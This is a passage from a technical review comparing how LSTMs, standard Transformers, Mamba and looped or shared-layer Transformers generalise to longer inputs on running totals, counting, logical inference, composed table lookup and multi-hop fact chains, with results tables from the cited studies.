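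The LSTM struggles with the task in the middle row for the same reason it struggled with the symbol task. It must store up to 20 numbers in its state and retrieve them in order, as it had to with the task tokens. The task in the bottom row resembles the rearranged sequences of Ramesh and colleagues, on which their LSTMs also did much better.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether a model reuses what it learns at one length for other lengths. If $N_n$ is the number of examples needed for sequences of length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed for all lengths up to $L$ together, the sharing factor is

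$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

A factor above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. For addition modulo 5, the Transformer's factor was 0.28 when it wrote the running totals after the input, which was the format it learned most easily. A single Transformer for all lengths therefore needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the total for separate Transformers, one for each length. In the other formats, its factor was around 1 or lower. The LSTM's factor was well above 1 when it predicted only the final total or the total at each token, and about 1 when it wrote the running totals after the input. The pattern was the same on the permutation task and with Transformers modelled on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia designs.

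A likely reason for the Transformer's low factor is its reliance on positions. To write the $k$-th running total after an input of $n$ numbers, it needs the $k$-th number, and the distance back to that number depends on $n$. When every sequence had 30 numbers, this distance was constant and the Transformer needed only 34 sequences. When lengths varied from 2 to 30, it needed 1,700. Relative position codes do not solve this, because the relative distance changes with the length. The study did not test this explanation directly.

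Longer sequences should make learning easier when each step has a label, and they did for the LSTM. As the maximum length rose from 5 to 30, the number of sequences the LSTM needed to learn addition modulo 5 with a label at each token fell from 153 to 47. The number the Transformer needed in its best format rose from 148 to 1,700.

On sequences twice as long as any in training, no Transformer did noticeably better than chance. LSTMs trained on a uniform mix of lengths with a label at each token scored at least 0.98, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LSTMs that had to write the totals afterwards also failed on longer sequences. So even on a task built from repeated updates, LSTMs generalised to longer sequences only when the training format let them make each update as the relevant token arrived.

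### Counting beyond the training range

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained models to output a running count and tested them on larger counts. A model that has counted only to 50 has never had to output "51", so it might fail there only because the word is unfamiliar. To avoid this, they put a number at the start of each sequence and had the model count on from it. Training then included every number up to 100 but never more than 50 items to count, while the test sequences had 51 to 100 items.

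They added three other tasks: counting modulo 10; selective counting, in which the model keeps a separate count for each of ten symbols; and a task that combines selection with counting modulo 4. The table gives percentage accuracy at positions beyond the training length, for the best of five runs. The LSTM had one layer and the other models had four. Rotary codes, which many current language models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their dot product depends on the distance between tokens.

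| Task | LSTM | Transformer, no position codes | Transformer, learned absolute codes | Transformer, rotary codes | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count on from a given number | 100 | 46.1 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Count modulo 10 | 100 | 11.8 | 100 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| Selective counting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 97.0 |
| Selective counting modulo 4 | 100 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 39.8 | 59.7 |

The LSTM was perfect on all four tasks, in its median run as well as its best. Transformers could do each task with some type of position code, but no single type worked for all four. Only rotary codes succeeded at counting on from a given number, and their accuracy fell from 98.9 to 22.1 per cent when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences instead of twice as long.

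Part of the difficulty comes from attention itself. If every token is the same and the position codes affect only queries and keys, all the value vectors are equal. Attention then returns

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v = v,$$

whatever the weights are, so the output at the fiftieth token is identical to the output at the first. This is why the Transformers with rotary codes, or with none, could not even fit the training data for counting modulo 10. A special token at the start of the sequence solves that problem, since a head with equal weights gives the start token a share of $1/n$. But the model must then turn this share into a count, and 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. With a start token, both types learned the training lengths perfectly but reached at most 41.6 per cent on longer ones.

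The Transformers that Wilson and Frank studied preferred a rule based on counting, but to apply it they needed only the proportions of the symbols, not an exact count. An LSTM can keep an exact count past the training range by adding the same amount to its state at each step.

Mamba also has a recurrent state, yet it failed on two of the four tasks. Chang and Bisk suspect that such models lost flexibility when their designers simplified the state update to allow parallel training, in particular by removing its nonlinear function. The missing nonlinearity cannot be the whole reason. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a recurrent model with the purely linear update

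$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1},$$

where each token selects a full matrix $A_{x_t}$. It learned addition modulo 5 from final totals alone, on sequences of up to 30 numbers, with about 1,100 examples. The LSTM did not learn this setting from the largest training set. Multiplying by one matrix per token closely mirrors the composition of group elements, so this design has much of the solution built in. Still, the comparison suggests that the current token must be able to transform the state freely, and that having a recurrent state is not enough.

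### Longer logical statements

In the logical inference task, a model reads two statements and decides how they are related. For example, "a" entails "a or b". The training statements contain up to six operators ("and", "or" and "not"), and the test statements contain seven to twelve. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Universal Transformer*, give the following accuracies in per cent:

| Model | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
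|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Standard Transformer | 51 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Sparse Universal Transformer | 98 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 88 | 81 |

The LSTM leads the standard Transformer by 37 points at seven operators and by 21 at twelve. The Transformer's accuracy hardly changes with length, which suggests that it did not learn to work through the nested structure at all. Both models' figures come from earlier papers, so nobody tuned the models together, but Tan and colleagues trained their own 12-layer standard Transformer and got about the same result.

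The third model is a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. At each step it chooses which attention heads and feed-forward networks to use for each token, and it can stop updating a token early. It used more steps on statements with more operators, as one would expect if it worked through them level by level. But the model differs from a standard Transformer in several ways, so its lead does not isolate the effect of reusing one layer.

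Three further tests kept certain combinations of operators out of training, such as "not" together with "and". The LSTM scored 80 per cent on the easiest test, the standard Transformer 53 and the Sparse Universal Transformer 97. On the hardest, they scored 59, 51 and 52 respectively. Repeating a layer evidently helped with greater length and with some new combinations of operators, but not all.

### Table lookup in two orders

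The composed table lookup task is close to the direct format of the symbol task. Each function is a random bijection on eight symbols. The model reads one symbol and a list of functions and must output the final result, with no intermediate steps. Guessing scores 12.5 per cent. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, trained models on chains of one to five functions and tested them on chains of nine or ten. They presented the input either forward, with the symbol first and then the functions in the order they are applied, or backward, with the whole sequence reversed.

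| Model | Forward (%) | Backward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 22 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer with shared layers | 13 | 12 |
| The same, with relative positions | 23 | 13 |
| The same, with relative positions and a copy gate | 99 | 19 |
| With geometric attention, no copy gate | 16 | 15 |
| With geometric attention and a copy gate | 100 | 100 |

In the forward order, the LSTM only has to remember the current symbol, which takes three bits, and replace it when the next function arrives. In the backward order, it reads all the functions before the symbol, so its state must determine the answer for any of the eight symbols. This means representing one of up to 8! = 40,320 combined functions, which takes only about 15 bits. Capacity is again sufficient, but the LSTM has to learn to combine functions with each other, which is much harder than applying one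 function to one symbol. In the backward order, it got only 59 per cent right even on chains as long as those in training.

Ramesh and colleagues also put the functions before the data, so their LSTMs read the input in the less favourable order. Their direct-format test is worth repeating with the data first. In the direct format, the LSTM composed nine or ten bijections on table lookup, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' Transformer could not compose even two. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ in their training sets and in the number of symbols per input.

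All the Transformers in the table share their weights between layers, a change that had helped on PCFG SET, yet the first two failed completely on longer chains. According to Csordás and colleagues, they also need a way to leave a token alone until its turn comes. Their copy gate computes

$$h^{(l+1)} = g \odot u + (1-g) \odot h^{(l)},$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the token's vector before layer $l$, $u$ is the result of the layer's usual computation, and the gate $g$ depends on what attention has found. At the start of training $g$ is about 0.05, so each token mostly keeps its old vector. The formula closely resembles the LSTM's cell update, but it operates from layer to layer instead of from token to token.

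Geometric attention makes a token attend to the nearest match. If several positions each match with a probability of 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9, the next 0.09 and the third 0.009. An operation such as fetching the result from a neighbouring token then works at any length. In the trained model, the gates opened one after another as each intermediate result became available. This model needed both changes, since geometric attention without the gate scored close to chance.

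The LSTMs lost their advantage when the computation did not run from one end of the input to the other. In nested arithmetic such as ((4 × 7) + 2), the model has to work out the innermost brackets first, wherever they are. After training on expressions up to five levels deep, the LSTM scored 74 per cent on seven or eight levels, the bidirectional LSTM 82, and the Transformer with relative positions 77. On nested list operations such as "the maximum of these numbers", the same three models scored 71, 57 and 79 per cent. The Transformer with the gate and geometric attention reached 98 per cent on arithmetic and 99 per cent on list operations.

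### Repeated updates and selection

Running totals, counting and table lookup in the forward order all have the form

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

with a state $s$ that takes few values and one function $F$ for every step. An LSTM uses the same weights at each token, so once it has learned $F$ it can apply it as often as necessary. A standard Transformer has separate weights in each layer. To compute the final state in one pass, it must either learn $F$ again in every layer that uses it or find some other method that handles many tokens at once. Such methods may work only at the lengths in the training data, and for some tasks complexity theory suggests that none exists for inputs of unlimited length.

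In a selection task such as looking up a phone number, by contrast, the model does not need to transform the items, but any of them might be needed later. A Transformer's stored keys and values suit this better than an LSTM's fixed-size state.

Many tasks need both selection and updating, and the format determines how much of each a network must do. When a Transformer writes out its intermediate results, it only has to fetch the latest result and the next function at each step, so a long series of updates becomes a series of selections. This explains why Ramesh and colleagues' Transformers succeeded in the step-by-step format, and why Transformers did better with written running totals in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments. The same format makes the task harder for an LSTM, because it must retrieve old inputs that it could have processed when it first read them.

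### Transformers that reuse their layers in a loop

If a standard Transformer fails at repeated updates because each layer has its own weights, running the same layers several times should help, even though attention stays the same. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of facts. For example, a model that has learned who performed "Imagine" and who that performer's spouse was should be able to output the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" in one pass. The researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation.

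In the first experiment, the training set contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 chains of two facts. Five per cent of the facts never appeared in any chain, and the test combined these facts with each other. The looped model ran a block of four layers $R$ times. With $R = 1$, which makes it a standard Transformer, it failed completely on the test. With $R = 2$ it began to generalise, and with $R = 4$ it learned faster, in about 2,000 epochs instead of 7,000. A standard Transformer with eight separate layers does as much computation as the $R = 2$ model and has twice as many layers to store facts in, but it never scored above zero on the test.

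The models' intermediate vectors show that the eight-layer Transformer did find the entity linking the two facts, but for the test facts only around the seventh layer. The remaining layer had no copy of the second fact, because training had never required that fact so late in a computation. In the looped model, the second pass uses the same weights as the first, so every fact is available again. Ramesh and colleagues had described this need for extra copies in their analysis of the direct format.

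The looped model with four passes first fitted its training data, then learned to handle new chains of facts that had occurred in other chains. It learned to combine facts that had never occurred in a chain only long after that, so a shorter experiment would have missed this last stage.

The second experiment used longer chains in which every relation was a permutation of 200 entities, much like a bijection in the symbol task. Kohli and colleagues added longer chains to the training set whenever a model reached 95 per cent on the current length. A model with six passes learned chains of up to 13 relations, and one with eight passes learned chains of up to 16. Given more passes after training, these models solved chains of 17 and 24 relations respectively. Standard Transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models with the same total depth, and did not generalise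 to anything longer.

As the number of passes increased, the model's preference for the correct answer rose to a peak and then declined, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline. Results also depended on the initial weights. With the usual initialisation, five runs of the same model behaved very differently, so for their main experiments they initialised the block to return its input unchanged.

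On an earlier version of the data, the result was much more impressive: models trained on chains of up to 40 relations seemed to solve chains of 80. When the researchers replaced parts of the model's activations with those from another chain, only replacements near the end of the chain made much difference. The last few relations in that dataset almost determined the answer, and the models had learned to ignore the rest. The researchers removed this shortcut by making each relation a permutation.

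*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) separates the contributions of attention and looping most clearly. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. Attention can reach only neighbouring points, so each pass moves information along at most one connection, and the number of passes limits how far it can travel. A single looped layer, trained on paths of up to five connections, was almost perfect on paths of up to eight if it made at least one pass per connection. With one pass too few, it performed at chance.

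On paths of six to twelve connections, the looped model averaged 75 per cent, compared with 57 for a Transformer with separate layers and 50 for guessing. The looped model's failures began at ten connections, but a wider version solved 84 per cent of those. That gain disappeared when even a tenth of the training loss came from requiring the final answer after every pass. Trained this way, the model scored 69 per cent on paths of twelve connections after a single pass, too early for it to have determined whether a path existed. It had probably learned to guess from features such as the number of connections in the graph. The step-by-step format instead supplies the correct intermediate result at each step.

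Looping did not improve generalisation on Chen's other two tasks. On nested logical expressions deeper than those in training, the looped model scored 95 per cent and a standard Transformer, which has separate layers, scored 97. On chains of family relations described in shuffled sentences, the looped model scored 60 per cent, within two points of the standard one. Looping did save parameters, since the standard Transformers had four to six times as many.

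Looping did not help consistently on the older benchmarks either. Tan and colleagues found that shared layers improved results on PCFG SET but not on SCAN's "jump" and length tests. Their shared-layer Transformer averaged 58.4 per cent on the hardest splits of CFQ, far above the original Transformer's score, but they also simplified the queries it had to write. They report no score on the simplified queries for a standard Transformer without pretraining, so the effect of sharing alone is unknown. On the "jump" test, applying a layer more often gives the model no further evidence that "jump" behaves like other verbs.
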